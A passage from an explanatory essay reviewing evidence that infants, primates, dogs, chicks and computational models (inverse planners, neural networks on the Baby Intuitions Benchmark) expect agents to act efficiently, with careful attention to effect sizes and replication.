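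The inborn part could be quite small. In 2012 Shimon Ullman and two colleagues described a computer model that starts with a simple ability to detect things that make other things move. It uses this ability to learn to recognise hands and to tell where people are looking. If infants develop in a similar way, they may be born with something that draws their attention to agents, and then learn by watching them that they act efficiently.

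Experience clearly affects which actions children can judge, whatever they start with as infants. In *Children do not distinguish efficient from inefficient actions during observation*, preschoolers and adults watched people grasp a hammer in efficient or awkward ways before pounding a peg. The researchers measured eye movements, pupil size and brain activity. Adults distinguished the two kinds of grasp on every measure, but preschoolers, who have trouble planning such grasps themselves, did so on none. A child can expect people to be efficient without knowing which grasp is efficient.

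### How large the effect is

Most experiments on efficiency test about 20 infants, whose looking times vary a lot, so averages across many experiments are more informative than any one result. The only such average for efficiency comes from Wik's 2021 student thesis, which reviews 15 papers covering 1,020 infants between 3 and 15 months old. The average effect of 0.43 mentioned earlier, from 36 conditions, means that roughly two in three infants looked longer at the inefficient action.

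The 36 results ranged from −0.42 to 2.75, and the largest came from a study of only 14 infants. Small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones. This could happen if researchers or journals left small studies with disappointing results unpublished, in which case the true average is below 0.43.

Wik's averages by age were 0.19 at about three and a half months (not reliably above zero), 0.57 at six to seven months, 0.32 at eight to ten months and 0.83 at 12 to 14 months. These figures don't show how the expectation develops, because infants of different ages took part in different experiments. Wik also included some conditions in which the researchers had expected a weak effect or none, which may have lowered the figure for the youngest infants.

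*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024), a later journal article with a larger and more careful analysis, combined 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months, some of them unpublished. It covers expectations about both agents and objects, such as that unsupported things fall. On average, infants looked at the unexpected event for about 2.1 seconds longer, or 25% longer, an effect size of 0.29. The difference was in the predicted direction in 62 of the 76 studies. Tests for publication bias gave mixed results, and two methods of correcting for it reduced the effect size to 0.17 and 0.23. Kunin and colleagues found no evidence that the effect differed between objects and agents.

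Effects of this size are hard to detect with 20 infants. If the true effect is 0.3 on the scale used in the earlier table of infant experiments, a study of 20 infants has only about a one in four chance of finding a reliable difference. It would need about 90 infants to have an 80% chance. A long run of successes in small studies therefore suggests either that efficiency produces a larger effect than this or that some failures went unreported.

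The evidence also comes from fairly few researchers. Shari Liu, who co-wrote the analysis, led the work behind 21 of the 107 studies in its full collection, which includes control conditions. Relying on few researchers doesn't make the results wrong, but new results from other laboratories would be more reassuring than more from hers.

Some critics think infants in these experiments look longer only because they are seeing something new. Kunin and colleagues tested this by comparing how infants responded to new sights and to unexpected events in the same studies. Infants who lost interest more quickly in the first part of an experiment then responded more strongly to new sights, but not to unexpected events. If both were responses to novelty, these infants should have responded more strongly to both.

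Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, are more doubtful about using looking time. They found that six-month-olds looked longer both when an object was simply new and when someone had secretly swapped it for another, so looking time didn't distinguish surprise from novelty, although the infants' looks towards other people did. This problem is less serious for the standard efficiency experiment, because a preference for novelty would work against the effect.

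### Repeating the experiments

Chuey, Asaba and colleagues (2021), in *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, repeated Liu and Spelke's main experiment over Zoom. The 27 infants looked at the needlessly high jump for 19.7 seconds on average and at the low jump for 14.1, compared with 16.2 and 11.4 in the original.

The close match is encouraging, especially as infants at home have more to distract them. However, Liu worked on both studies, and the infants tested online were older. They averaged more than ten months, and the youngest was nearly seven months old, while the oldest in the original study was just over six. The repeat therefore supports the finding in general but doesn't test whether infants have the expectation at six months.

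Vizmathy, Begus and colleagues (2024), in *Better Together*, found the expectation with a different task. Two characters could reach their apples by either of two routes. Each had to push a small block once to clear one route, or a larger block three times to clear the other. The 24 fourteen-month-olds looked longer when the characters chose the harder route (10.3 seconds against 8.1). Gergely co-wrote the paper, so this isn't an entirely independent check either.

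The same study also shows that another consideration can outweigh efficiency. When the harder route had one big block that the characters pushed together, a new group of infants looked longer at the easier route, where the characters worked separately (7.5 seconds against 6.0). The infants apparently expected the characters to cooperate even though it took three pushes each instead of one, as if they explained the extra effort by something the characters wanted. When both routes required cooperation, Vizmathy and colleagues found no evidence that infants expected the easier one. Mascaro and Csibra had found that infants of the same age do expect teamwork to be efficient, so the null result needs repeating.

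A much stronger check would be for many independent laboratories to run the same experiment. ManyBabies, a consortium founded in 2015, organises such tests. According to *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, an overview of its first decade, some findings about infants replicate well and others don't. No comparable test of the efficiency expectation has appeared yet.

The famous finding that infants prefer characters who help others to characters who hinder them did not replicate in two later tests. Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported in 2007 that infants reached for the helper. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. The ManyBabies test didn't find the preference either. But *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*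 reports that the preference did appear when researchers used a different helping scene and measured looking instead of reaching.

These failures don't count directly against the efficiency expectation, which concerns how agents move, not which agents infants like. The helper experiments also usually recorded a single reach from each infant, which is a cruder measure than several looking times. But the failures do show that a well-known finding about infants can rest on small studies for years and then fail to replicate in a larger one. That concern applies more directly to other experiments in which infants choose between characters, such as Woo's, which found that 15-month-olds forgive a mistake made in ignorance. In that experiment, 19 of 24 infants reached for the well-meaning character. Chuey and colleagues report that infants also favoured that character in an online version that measured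 looking rather than reaching, but the same researchers ran both experiments.

### Strength, age and origin

It is reasonable to believe that infants expect efficient action, and that the average effect on their looking time is modest, probably smaller than the early experiments suggested. The expectation itself could still be strong, because the effect size measures the difference in looking time relative to how much looking times vary, and much of that variation comes from hunger, tiredness and boredom. An infant might be very surprised by a needless jump and still look away because it is sleepy.

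An infant who looks longer at the efficient action may or may not expect agents to act efficiently, and a group average can't distinguish these cases. The argument that humans share assumptions about other minds requires nearly everyone to have them, but an average effect could come from only some of the infants. The infants are also probably a narrow sample, since Kunin and colleagues think that most studies tested mainly White infants in North America and Western Europe.

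The evidence is best for infants around their first birthday, when experiments have found the expectation using animated shapes, puppets and human hands. It is fairly good at six months, though no one has directly replicated the best experiment at that age with infants as young. At three months, it comes mainly from one laboratory's experiments with a hand that makes a ball light up. The laboratory replicated that result, but it may show only that infants notice when an obstacle has gone.

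Infants can expect agents to act efficiently before they can pick things up themselves, so the expectation can't come entirely from practice at grasping. Nobody has shown that it is innate, because even the youngest infants tested had watched people for three months. But it appears early and extends to unfamiliar agents, so infants probably start with some bias towards finding agents and noticing what they bring about. Researchers don't yet know whether infants also start out expecting those agents to be efficient.

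## Evidence from other animals

If other animals share infants' expectation of efficient action, that expectation can arise without human language or teaching. However, similar behaviour in two species can rest on different mechanisms. One species might be born expecting agents to save effort, while another learns from thousands of meals that hands move straight towards food. Most of the animals in these experiments live among people, so they have had plenty of time to learn this.

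### Walls, blocks and familiar hands

In 2004 Claudia Uller reported showing a version of the jumping-circle animation to four chimpanzees aged 5 to 11 months, who had lived in a nursery since birth. A block passed over a wall in a curve and touched a ball. The wall then disappeared, and the block took either the same curve or a straight path. In clips of about ten seconds, the chimpanzees looked at the curve for an average of 6.0 seconds and at the straight path for 2.4 seconds.

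The same four chimpanzees also saw a control version, in which the wall stood behind the block from the start, so the curve was never necessary. They looked longer at the straight path (5.7 seconds, against 2.7 for the curved path), as they would if they simply liked new movements. But when the wall had been in the way, they looked longer at the familiar curved path.

All four chimpanzees showed both patterns. The first difference gives d = 1.95, more than twice the largest value in the earlier table of infant experiments, but four animals are far too few to trust that figure. Uller had also retracted an earlier version with adult chimpanzees, partly because some clips ran longer than others.

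Macaques, which are more distantly related to humans, seem to have a narrower expectation. *The evolution of social cognition* (Rochat, Serra and colleagues, 2008) found that macaques also looked longer at less efficient actions, but only when the action had a goal they could see and already knew. They did not look longer when a movement had no goal or reached its goal in an unusual way. Rochat and colleagues conclude that macaques judge how well an action serves goals they know from experience.

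A macaque could expect a hand to act efficiently after learning how hands usually take food. Human infants seem to have a broader expectation, since by six months they also expect a ball with eyes to move efficiently. Uller's four chimpanzees had no earlier experience of blocks that move by themselves on a screen, so their expectation may be broad too, but the evidence for this comes only from those four animals.

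Familiarity also matters when apes predict where a hand will go. The Association for Psychological Science's *Great Apes Share Our Ability to Predict Goal-Oriented Actions* describes an eye-tracking study of 19 apes by Fumihiro Kano and Josep Call. After apes had seen a person repeatedly reach for one object, they looked at that object before the hand arrived, even when it had swapped places with another object. They did not make this prediction for a mechanical claw.

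### An elbow, a foot and full hands

In 2007, Justin Wood, Marc Hauser and two colleagues tested whether other primates take into account that an action can be sensible in one situation and odd in another. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Primates expect others to act rationally* (2007), they tested more than 120 cotton-top tamarins, rhesus macaques and chimpanzees. In the first experiment, a person either grasped one of two food containers or let a hand flop onto it. All three species searched the container more often after a grasp. In the second, the person touched a container with an elbow. The animals searched it more often if the person's hands were full than if they were empty.

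The first result could come from having seen hands grasp food. The second is harder to explain that way, because the elbow did the same thing whether the hands were full or empty. An animal that expects efficient action can make sense of a person using an elbow when their hands are full. When the hands are empty, the person could easily have used one, so the elbow's touch is a poor sign of where the food is. The animals apparently gave such touches less weight, rather than concluding that the person was pointing out food in a silly way.

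This study calls for caution because Harvard later found Hauser solely responsible for eight cases of scientific misconduct. Kumar and Wu, in *Harvard Professor Marc Hauser Replicates Findings in Study Cited in Misconduct Investigation*, report that the raw data for the rhesus macaques had gone missing. Wood and Hauser, two of the original researchers, repeated the macaque experiments, and *Science* published the successful replication in 2011 after an unusually careful review. This is reassuring, but the replication was not independent.

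Other tests of whether primates distinguish deliberate acts from accidents have given inconsistent results, as Pretot (2018) notes. The macaque version of *Unwilling versus unable* describes an experiment in which a person deliberately placed a marker on one box and accidentally dropped it on another. Two- and three-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans all preferred the box that was marked deliberately. A similar experiment with chimpanzees found no such preference.

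Wood's team suggested that the ability to judge actions by their circumstances evolved as long as 40 million years ago. The agreement between the three species would support this date if they had all inherited the ability, but it is much weaker evidence if each species can learn how people with full hands behave.

The lamp experiment with infants has a counterpart in chimpanzees. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (Tomasello, 2022) describes a 2007 study by David Buttelmann and colleagues in which human-raised chimpanzees watched a person do things in strange ways, such as turning on a light with a foot. The chimpanzees copied the strange method when the person's hands were free, but not when they were occupied. Tomasello concludes that the chimpanzees understood why the person had used the foot.

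The competing explanations of the lamp experiment apply here too. For example, whatever occupied the person's hands may have drawn the chimpanzees' attention away from the foot. The finding also didn't extend well to apes raised by their mothers. When Buttelmann's team let such apes watch a person choose a tool, either freely or because the alternative was out of reach, only orangutans took the difference into account. Chimpanzees that grow up with people may learn to look for reasons for people's actions.

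### Food that never arrives

Researchers first tested whether infants and chimpanzees can tell unwillingness from inability, and have since tested half a dozen other species. In *Unwilling versus unable*, the chimpanzee study, a person who had been passing food through a panel stopped and acted unwilling in one of three ways: staring at the food, eating it or teasing the chimpanzee with it. The study matched each of these with two conditions in which the person seemed unable to pass the food, but the food and the person's gaze moved in much the same way. The two matched with teasing were dropping the food by accident and trying to push it through a hole that was too small. This matching makes it harder for an ape to succeed by recognising a single movement.

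Tomasello reports that the chimpanzees were impatient with unwilling people and patient with unable ones. Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *Unwilling or unable?*, report a less consistent pattern. The chimpanzees begged more when the person teased them than when something blocked the food, but not reliably more than when the person dropped it. They left sooner after teasing than after dropping, but not reliably sooner than when something blocked the food.

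The table summarises the later versions that Völter and colleagues describe, along with their own two experiments.

| Animals | Number | Kinds of inability | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 12 | Dropping, blocked | Begged more at teasing than when blocked; left sooner after teasing than dropping |
| Capuchin monkeys | 6 | Dropping, blocked | Reacted differently to teasing and dropping |
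| Tonkean macaques | 15 | Blocked | Reacted differently to teasing and blocking |
| African grey parrots | 3 | Blocked | Reacted differently to teasing and blocking |
| Horses | 21 | Dropping, blocked | Reacted differently to teasing and dropping |
| Dogs (2021) | 51 | Dropping, blocked | Took longest to walk round to a person who teased |
| Dogs (2023, first experiment) | 48 | Dropping, blocked | Stayed away longer after teasing than dropping, and longest when blocked |
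| Dogs (2023, second experiment) | 48 | Dropping | Stayed away longer after teasing |

In the 2021 experiment, *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*, the person said "ha-ha!" when teasing and "oops!" when dropping the food, so the dogs may have responded to familiar sounds. Völter and colleagues removed this cue by keeping the person silent and masked. Human scorers found that dogs were more willing to wait for a clumsy person than for a teasing one, and eight cameras and a tracking program confirmed this.

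The blocked trials show why waiting is an ambiguous measure. The person was willing to give food in both the blocked and the dropping trials, yet the dogs stayed away longest when the panel was closed. They may still have understood the person, because a closed panel makes food unlikely however generous the person is. But if dogs leave only because food seems unlikely, they can behave correctly without considering what the person wants. Pet dogs could learn from experience when food is likely, since they often get food that people drop, and people often snatch food away when a dog isn't allowed to have it.

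An observer who has worked out what a person wants should be able to use that knowledge later. In the second experiment, one person did all the teasing and another, the clumsy person, did all the dropping. Both then stood still while the dogs walked freely. Of the 47 dogs that approached someone, 47% went to the clumsy person first. When each person pointed to a different bowl, the dogs chose the clumsy person's bowl 46% of the time. Neither figure differs reliably from 50%. Both people had fed the dogs successfully between the test trials, which may have cancelled any preference.

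Better evidence that animals read goals comes from experiments in which a person acts the same way each time and only the preceding events differ. Tomasello describes one in which a person sitting near a chimpanzee stood up and turned towards a distant bucket of food. Chimpanzees usually hurried to the bucket to get there first. If a walkie-talkie had just sounded from the same direction, they stayed put for longer, as if they expected the person to fetch it. They seem to have inferred different goals from the same movement, which they could do only by using other information.

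### Steps that achieve nothing

Children sometimes copy actions that chimpanzees leave out. *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) showed this with a puzzle box. Young wild-born chimpanzees from an African sanctuary and children aged three to four watched a person use a tool to get a reward out of the box. Only some of the person's actions helped to release the reward.

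When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees and children could not see which actions mattered, and both copied useful and useless ones. When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees mostly dropped the useless actions, but the children kept copying them.

Infants already look longer at a needless detour, so three-year-olds can probably recognise wasted effort in general, even though they copy the extra step and chimpanzees don't. The children may assume that an adult who bothers to do something has a reason, or that this is how people open such boxes. They may also want to please the adult or join in. In each of these explanations, the extra step serves some purpose, and none requires the child to think that the adult has made a mistake.

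Leaving out a step also doesn't show that a chimpanzee thinks the demonstrator foolish. The chimpanzee needs to know only that the step doesn't help to get the reward, and it may care mainly about results. In *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning*, Call, Carpenter and Tomasello (2005) found that chimpanzees mostly reproduce the results of a demonstration, while children often reproduce the actions.

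Upbringing may explain part of the difference between chimpanzees and children. Buttelmann's human-raised chimpanzees copied a person who used a foot for no visible reason, even though the chimpanzees could have used their hands. Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees had come from the wild, while children of three have spent their lives learning from adults, so comparing the two mixes a difference in species with a difference in experience.

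### Chicks that have never seen an agent

Studying newly hatched chicks avoids the problem of earlier experience. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* explains that chicks can walk on their first day and that researchers can raise them without a mother hen or other caregiver, controlling everything they see.

*Life is in motion (through a chick’s eye)* (Lemaire and Vallortigara, 2022) reviews experiments showing that chicks have strong preferences about motion. Chicks preferred an object that started moving by itself to one that moved only after something hit it. They also preferred objects that changed speed to objects that moved at a constant speed, a result researchers have replicated twice. Given a choice between moving dots that traced the joints of a walking hen and dots that moved rigidly or at random, inexperienced chicks approached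 the hen. They found a walking cat just as attractive, so they were not recognising their own species.

Like chicks, human newborns respond differently to objects that move by themselves, and two-day-old babies look longer at dots that move like a walking animal. Because chicks and humans are very distant relatives, Lemaire and Vallortigara suggest that these preferences come from a common vertebrate ancestor. Even if they are wrong, the chick experiments show that an animal can be drawn to signs of life without having learned what living things look like.

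*A spontaneous gravity prior* reports that chicks prefer objects that move upwards, and describes such preferences as priors that direct young animals' attention towards living things. These priors are inductive biases in the broad sense, but they contain no assumptions about what a living thing wants or how well it pursues its goals. A chick that approaches whatever moves by itself will meet more agents and so have more chances to learn about them. This resembles Shimon Ullman's model of infant learning, in which a simple inborn detector leads to much richer knowledge.

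Recent experiments have studied interactions instead of single objects. Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024), in *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, showed visually inexperienced chicks pairs of hens made of moving dots, and found that female chicks were sensitive to whether the hens faced each other. *Sensitivity to the role of an animated agent from observed interactions* tests whether chicks prefer an agent that approaches another to one that repels it. Neither experiment varies how efficiently an agent reaches its goal.

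Chasing comes closer, because an ideal chaser takes the shortest path to its target. Dogs can tell chasing from unrelated movement without training, but Lemaire and Vallortigara say that nobody yet knows whether animals need experience to recognise a chase.

It seems possible to run the jumping-circle experiment with chicks, but the usual measure would make the results hard to interpret. Researchers mostly record which object a chick approaches, and Rosa-Salva, Hernik and colleagues (2023), in *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation*, suggest that chicks may prefer objects that behave variably. A chick might therefore approach an agent that makes needless detours because its path is more varied. To show that chicks expect agents to move efficiently, researchers would have to keep the movements identical and change only whether an obstacle made them necessary.

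### What an animal would need to see a mistake

Chicks and human newborns are both attracted to signs of life, and apes, monkeys and dogs seem to treat some human actions as having goals. Direct evidence that other animals expect efficiency is much more limited, and comes mainly from Uller's four chimpanzees, macaques watching familiar actions, and the animals that searched where an elbow touched. No other species has shown the range found in human infants, who apply the expectation to unfamiliar agents and use an agent's effort to infer how much it values a goal, though few researchers have tried such tests with animals.

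Chimpanzees have some of the abilities needed to recognise a mistake, including a sense of what others know. In experiments by Brian Hare and colleagues, a low-ranking chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant one. It preferred food that the dominant had not seen anyone hide. When the experimenters replaced a dominant that had watched the food being hidden with one that hadn't, the low-ranking chimpanzee was willing to take the food. It could therefore predict that a rival would miss food it didn't know about. However, great apes have consistently failed tests that require them to act on another's false belief. Some of their eye movements still suggest that they may anticipate what a mistaken person will do.

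Apes also use their own experience to judge others, as Armstrong's evolutionary account says people do. In a study that Tomasello describes, chimpanzees learned that they could see through the lid of one box from straight above but not from the side. Later they competed for food with a person who was looking from straight above. The lid now looked opaque to the chimpanzees, but they avoided that box, apparently because they knew the person could see through it. Tomasello proposes that apes first evolved the ability to monitor their own goals, perceptions and uncertainty, and then attributed the same states to rivals.

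If so, an ape that knows it sometimes chooses badly might suspect the same of others, but no experiment described here shows an ape doing this. The person who drops food has slipped, the person behind the closed panel faces an obstacle, and the rival that misses hidden food doesn't know about it. Even the empty-handed person who uses an elbow may seem to be doing something unrelated to food. A real test would show apes someone who wants a piece of food, can see an easy way to get it and repeatedly takes a worse one. To pass, the apes would have to expect that person to still want the food but choose badly again.

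## What models must assume to judge as people do

Anyone who programs a computer to interpret behaviour has to write down what the program assumes about other minds, whereas psychologists have to guess what an infant or an ape assumes. Researchers can then remove an assumption from the program, or let the program learn it from examples, and check whether its judgements still match people's.

### Working back from actions to wants

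In 2009 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested how well inverse planning explains people's guesses about goals. Participants watched a dot move through a simple maze with three possible goals, and at certain points they rated how likely each goal was. The model assumed that the dot was noisily rational and knew the whole maze. Its probabilities closely matched the participants' average ratings, and fit them better than a rule based only on the dot's latest movement.

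In the first experiment, the version of the model that best fitted people's judgements allowed the dot to change its goal along the way, so doubling back could be explained as a change of mind. This version represented mistakes only as random noise.

Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues proposed a broader theory in 2016, the naive utility calculus. On this theory, people expect others to maximise reward minus cost, and allow both to vary from person to person. Someone who ignores a free cake across the road may not want it, or may be too tired to cross. An observer needs to see several choices to tell these explanations apart. In a later test, participants watched an astronaut cross different kinds of ground and sometimes stop to collect packages. The model's estimates of how hard the astronaut found the ground, and how much it wanted the packages, were close to the participants' average estimates.

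A good fit doesn't show that people do the full calculation. In Jern and colleagues' experiment with sweets, the order predicted by noisy rationality correlated at 0.98 with the students' average order. But *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.76 for a much simpler rule, that a more surprising choice reveals a stronger liking. For electric shocks, two versions of the full model reached 0.90 and 0.93, and the simple rule reached 0.61. These correlations use average rankings, so the high figures for shocks hide the disagreement between individual students.

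*AGENT* (2021) tests models on a wider range of judgements, including preferences, efficiency, hidden obstacles and trade-offs between effort and reward, and compares their answers with human ratings. A model based on inverse planning did better than a neural network, especially in situations unlike those used for training. But the inverse planner needs an accurate 3D description of each scene and a built-in model of physics, which programmers can't always supply outside a simulation.

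### Planners that do not look far enough ahead

Under noisy rationality, the worse an error's consequences, the less likely it is, so the formula can hardly explain why people lock themselves out of their homes. In 2020, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed a different model of planning, in which a simulated agent searches for a plan until it has used up a limited amount of effort, follows the best partial plan it has found, and then searches again. The agent makes mistakes when a longer search would have revealed a problem.

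In 2021 Arwa Alanqary and colleagues, including Zhi-Xuan, added two other kinds of mistake. An agent could confuse its goal with a similar one, or do something it hadn't intended. Participants inferred agents' goals in a puzzle with gems behind locked doors and in a task with stacked blocks. The model that allowed for mistakes explained participants' inferences better than the alternatives.

A wrong turn can reveal a person's goal. In an invented example, a visitor stands at a fork in a garden maze, with a café three blocks to the east and a fountain three blocks to the north. The east path bends out of sight and ends at a hedge after two blocks, so the visitor can reach either place only by the north path. Turning east wastes four blocks, whichever goal the visitor has.

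If each block carries a penalty of 1 and β = 1, a visitor who has worked out the whole route turns east 1.8% of the time, whether the goal is the café or the fountain. An observer who assumes that everyone plans this way therefore learns nothing about the goal from the wrong turn.

Now suppose one in four visitors look only one block ahead and assume the ground beyond is open. To these visitors, the café seems three blocks away by the east path and five by the north path. The fountain seems five blocks away by the east path and three by the north path.

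| Goal | Turns east after planning the whole route | Turns east after looking one block ahead | Turns east overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 1.8% | 88% | 23% |
| Fountain | 1.8% | 12% | 4% |

If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the wrong turn raises the probability that the visitor wants the café from 50% to 84%, and the probability that the visitor is short-sighted from 25% to 90%. The observer can conclude from this one action that the visitor wants the café and has made a mistake in trying to reach it.

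The conclusion depends on the observer's prior. If the observer thinks only one visitor in a hundred is short-sighted, the probability that the visitor wants the café rises to just 58%. The conclusion also depends on which goals the observer considers. Suppose there is a bench at the end of the east path, one visitor in ten wants to sit there, and those visitors turn east nine times in ten. The probability of the café then falls to 49%, and the probability of the bench is 42%. If the visitor reaches the bench and immediately turns back, the observer can probably rule it out as the goal, but only by assuming that someone who wanted to sit there would have done so.

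These models therefore don't avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. A programmer had to include short-sighted planning in the list of possible planners, because the visitor's walk didn't supply the idea. An observer with the same list still couldn't explain a price that follows a social security number, because looking further ahead wouldn't remove the number's influence.

### Infants and neural networks take the same test

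Researchers can also give a program no assumptions about agents and let it learn by watching them. In 2021, Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues published the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, a set of animations for testing whether such programs learn to expect what infants expect. The animations show a grid from above, with simple shapes moving among walls and objects. Eight clips establish how an agent behaves, and a test clip then shows it doing something expected or unexpected. Researchers measure a program's surprise by its error in predicting what happens next.

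Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed the animations to 11-month-olds over Zoom and measured how long they looked. A first experiment with 26 infants used two of the tasks, and the infants looked longer at the unexpected clip in both. The researchers registered their predictions in advance for the main experiment, which used all six tasks and included 58 infants and 288 sessions.

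| Task | Clip that should be more surprising | Sessions | p | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | After two objects swap places, the agent goes to the one it used to ignore | 48 | .049 | 0.29 |
| Several agents | The original agent, rather than a new one, goes to the object it used to ignore | 49 | .071 | −0.26 |
| Blocked goal | The agent abandons its usual object although it could still reach it | 47 | .891 | about 0 |
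| Efficient agent | An agent that used to go around walls takes the same detour when it no longer needs to | 47 | .008 | 0.41 |
| Inefficient agent | An agent that always took needless detours takes another | 49 | .119 | 0.23 |
| Tool | The agent fetches a key although no barrier blocks its goal | 48 | .853 | about 0 |

The p column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if infants had no expectation. The values of d were calculated from the reported test statistics and are on the same scale as those in the earlier table of infant experiments. A negative d means infants looked longer at the clip that was supposed to be less surprising.

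The efficiency result is the most secure. If there were no real effects, six tests would still produce at least one p-value below .05 about a quarter of the time, so the goal result would be weak if the first experiment hadn't found it too. The efficiency result is also new in that infants had to understand a maze seen from above, in which the agent had no eyes, face or limbs.

Stojnić and colleagues suggest reasons for the null results. In the task with several agents, the new agent appeared only in the clip that infants were meant to expect, so they may have looked at it because it was new. In the task with a blocked goal, the walls moved between the first clips and the test, and infants may have thought the agent was in a different place. The key may have confused them because they had never used anything like it. Infants have passed tests of all three ideas in other studies, so these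 results don't show that 11-month-olds lack them.

### Eight needless detours

The inefficient agent followed the same curved paths as the efficient one, but no walls were in its way. An observer who can learn that an agent is bad at finding routes should stop being surprised by its detours. Suppose a good planner takes a needless detour one time in 20, and an aimless agent takes one half the time. Each detour is then 10 times as likely to come from an aimless agent as from a good planner, so a run of eight is 100 million times as likely.

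After watching an agent take eight detours, infants showed no sign of expecting a ninth. If anything, they looked longer when the agent took another detour than when it took the efficient route. Their reaction to this agent also did not differ reliably from their reaction to the efficient agent (p = .484).

Stojnić and colleagues describe this as infants expecting efficiency even from a previously inefficient agent. That claim is too strong, because the 95% range for d runs from just below zero to about 0.5. The infants may have expected efficiency from this agent as strongly as from the other, or not at all. Finding no difference between the two tasks doesn't show which is true.

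An earlier finding suggests why the result is so unclear. Liu and Spelke found that six-month-olds expected a previously inefficient agent to act efficiently once it met a new obstacle. The benchmark's test changed both the number and position of the walls, which may have had the same effect, but only weakly or only in some infants.

### What the first networks learned

Stojnić and colleagues tested three neural networks on the same clips. Two predicted the agent's next movement, and the third predicted the next frame of the video. All three were trained on thousands of simpler clips in which agents behaved as expected. The training clips showed agents moving to objects, choosing between nearby objects and using keys, but the networks had to combine what they learned from these clips to pass the tests.

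The networks learned to expect efficiency from agents that had been efficient, and more strongly than infants did, but they didn't expect it from agents that had been inefficient. They also failed the goal task, where one network expected the agent to return to the same place rather than the same object, and the others had no clear expectation. The networks seemed to account for the fact that an agent needs the key only when a barrier is in the way, but they no longer succeeded when the barrier was present and irrelevant.

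Stojnić and colleagues also calculated how far each network's pattern of surprise was from the infants' across all six tasks. The distances were 0.30, 0.32 and 0.49. An imaginary observer that was always equally surprised by both clips had a distance of 0.14, smaller than any network's. The networks did poorly, but the comparison also reflects how little the infants' looking differed between clips in most of the tasks.

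### Later models on the same benchmark

Those networks were small, and two had fewer than a million adjustable parameters. Later models, using several different methods, have done better. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model gave a higher surprise score to the clip the benchmark's designers considered unexpected. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Bayesian model with built-in assumptions (2022) | Three original networks | Video transformer (2023) | Graph network (2024) |
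|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 100 | 26–48 | 81 | 49 |
| Several agents | 99 | 48–50 | 49 | 75 |
| Blocked goal | 100 | 74–82 | 86 | 86 |
| Efficient agent | 95 | 93–99 | 98 | 98 |
| Inefficient agent | 97 | 50–74 | 34 | 86 |
| Tool | 99 | 67–80 | 85 | 72 |

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) presents the Bayesian model. The model assumes that every agent has its own preferences among the objects and its own value of β, that each step carries a penalty, and that agents ignore objects they can't reach. It starts with priors over the preferences and β, then updates both after every clip. After several needless detours, it lowers its estimate of β and so assigns a higher probability to another detour.

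Each of these assumptions closely matches one of the tasks, so the high scores show that the assumptions are enough, not that they are necessary. The model also had the advantage of receiving the positions of the agents and objects directly instead of having to find them in a video, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tuned its measure of surprise on artificial clips. *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) leaves the model out of its comparison because of the model's strong assumptions and different measure of surprise.

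Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, trained a video transformer, a network that learns which parts of earlier frames matter for predicting later ones. It passed the goal task 81% of the time, so a network can learn from video alone to predict that agents will pursue objects rather than places. But some of its successes came from shortcuts. In training, the key had always been beside the agent, so the network often predicted that the agent's first step would be onto the key, even when the key was far away. It also predicted that the barrier would vanish by the end of a clip whether or not the agent had used the key.

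Bortoletto and colleagues' network receives a list of the objects in each frame, with their shapes, colours and relative positions, instead of the raw video. It was the first neural network to do well at linking preferences to particular agents. When the researchers changed this built-in structure slightly, letting the network represent only relations between neighbouring objects, its score for linking preferences to agents rose to 98%, but its score for expecting an efficient path fell to 32%. So even the learned expectation of efficiency depended on the network's design.

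The most revealing scores are for the inefficient agent. The benchmark counts a model as correct if it rates a detour as more surprising from the previously efficient agent than from the inefficient one. Hein and Diepold's network was marked wrong two times out of three. They argue that its answer resembles the infants' because it predicts efficient action from both agents. Bortoletto and colleagues' network was marked correct 86% of the time, and they also describe its predictions as close to infants' expectations. The infant data can't show which network is closer, because infants showed no reliable difference between the two agents.

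Hein and Diepold found out why their network ignored the agent's history. Its early layers represented an inefficient agent differently from an efficient one, but this difference had almost disappeared by the later layers. The training examples included no inefficient agents, so the network learned to treat all agents as efficient, just as it would if that assumption had been built in. Infants might learn the same assumption if nearly everyone they watch moves efficiently.

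Networks can thus acquire a simple expectation of efficiency without starting with a concept of goals or costs. They have had more trouble learning which goal belongs to which agent and what tools are for. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) mentions a 2024 neural model that learned without labels and still had difficulty attributing goals. None of these tasks requires a network to distinguish an error from an unusual taste. An agent that keeps taking a curved path may be bad at planning or may like curves, and a network could predict its next movement well without determining which is true.

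### Language models expect people to maximise

Large language models, by contrast, learn mainly from human-written text, which is full of explanations of why people act as they do. Liu and colleagues, a different team from the one that studied danger and effort with infants, tested what five of these models assume about human choices. They ran the preference tests in April and May 2024, so none of the models is recent.

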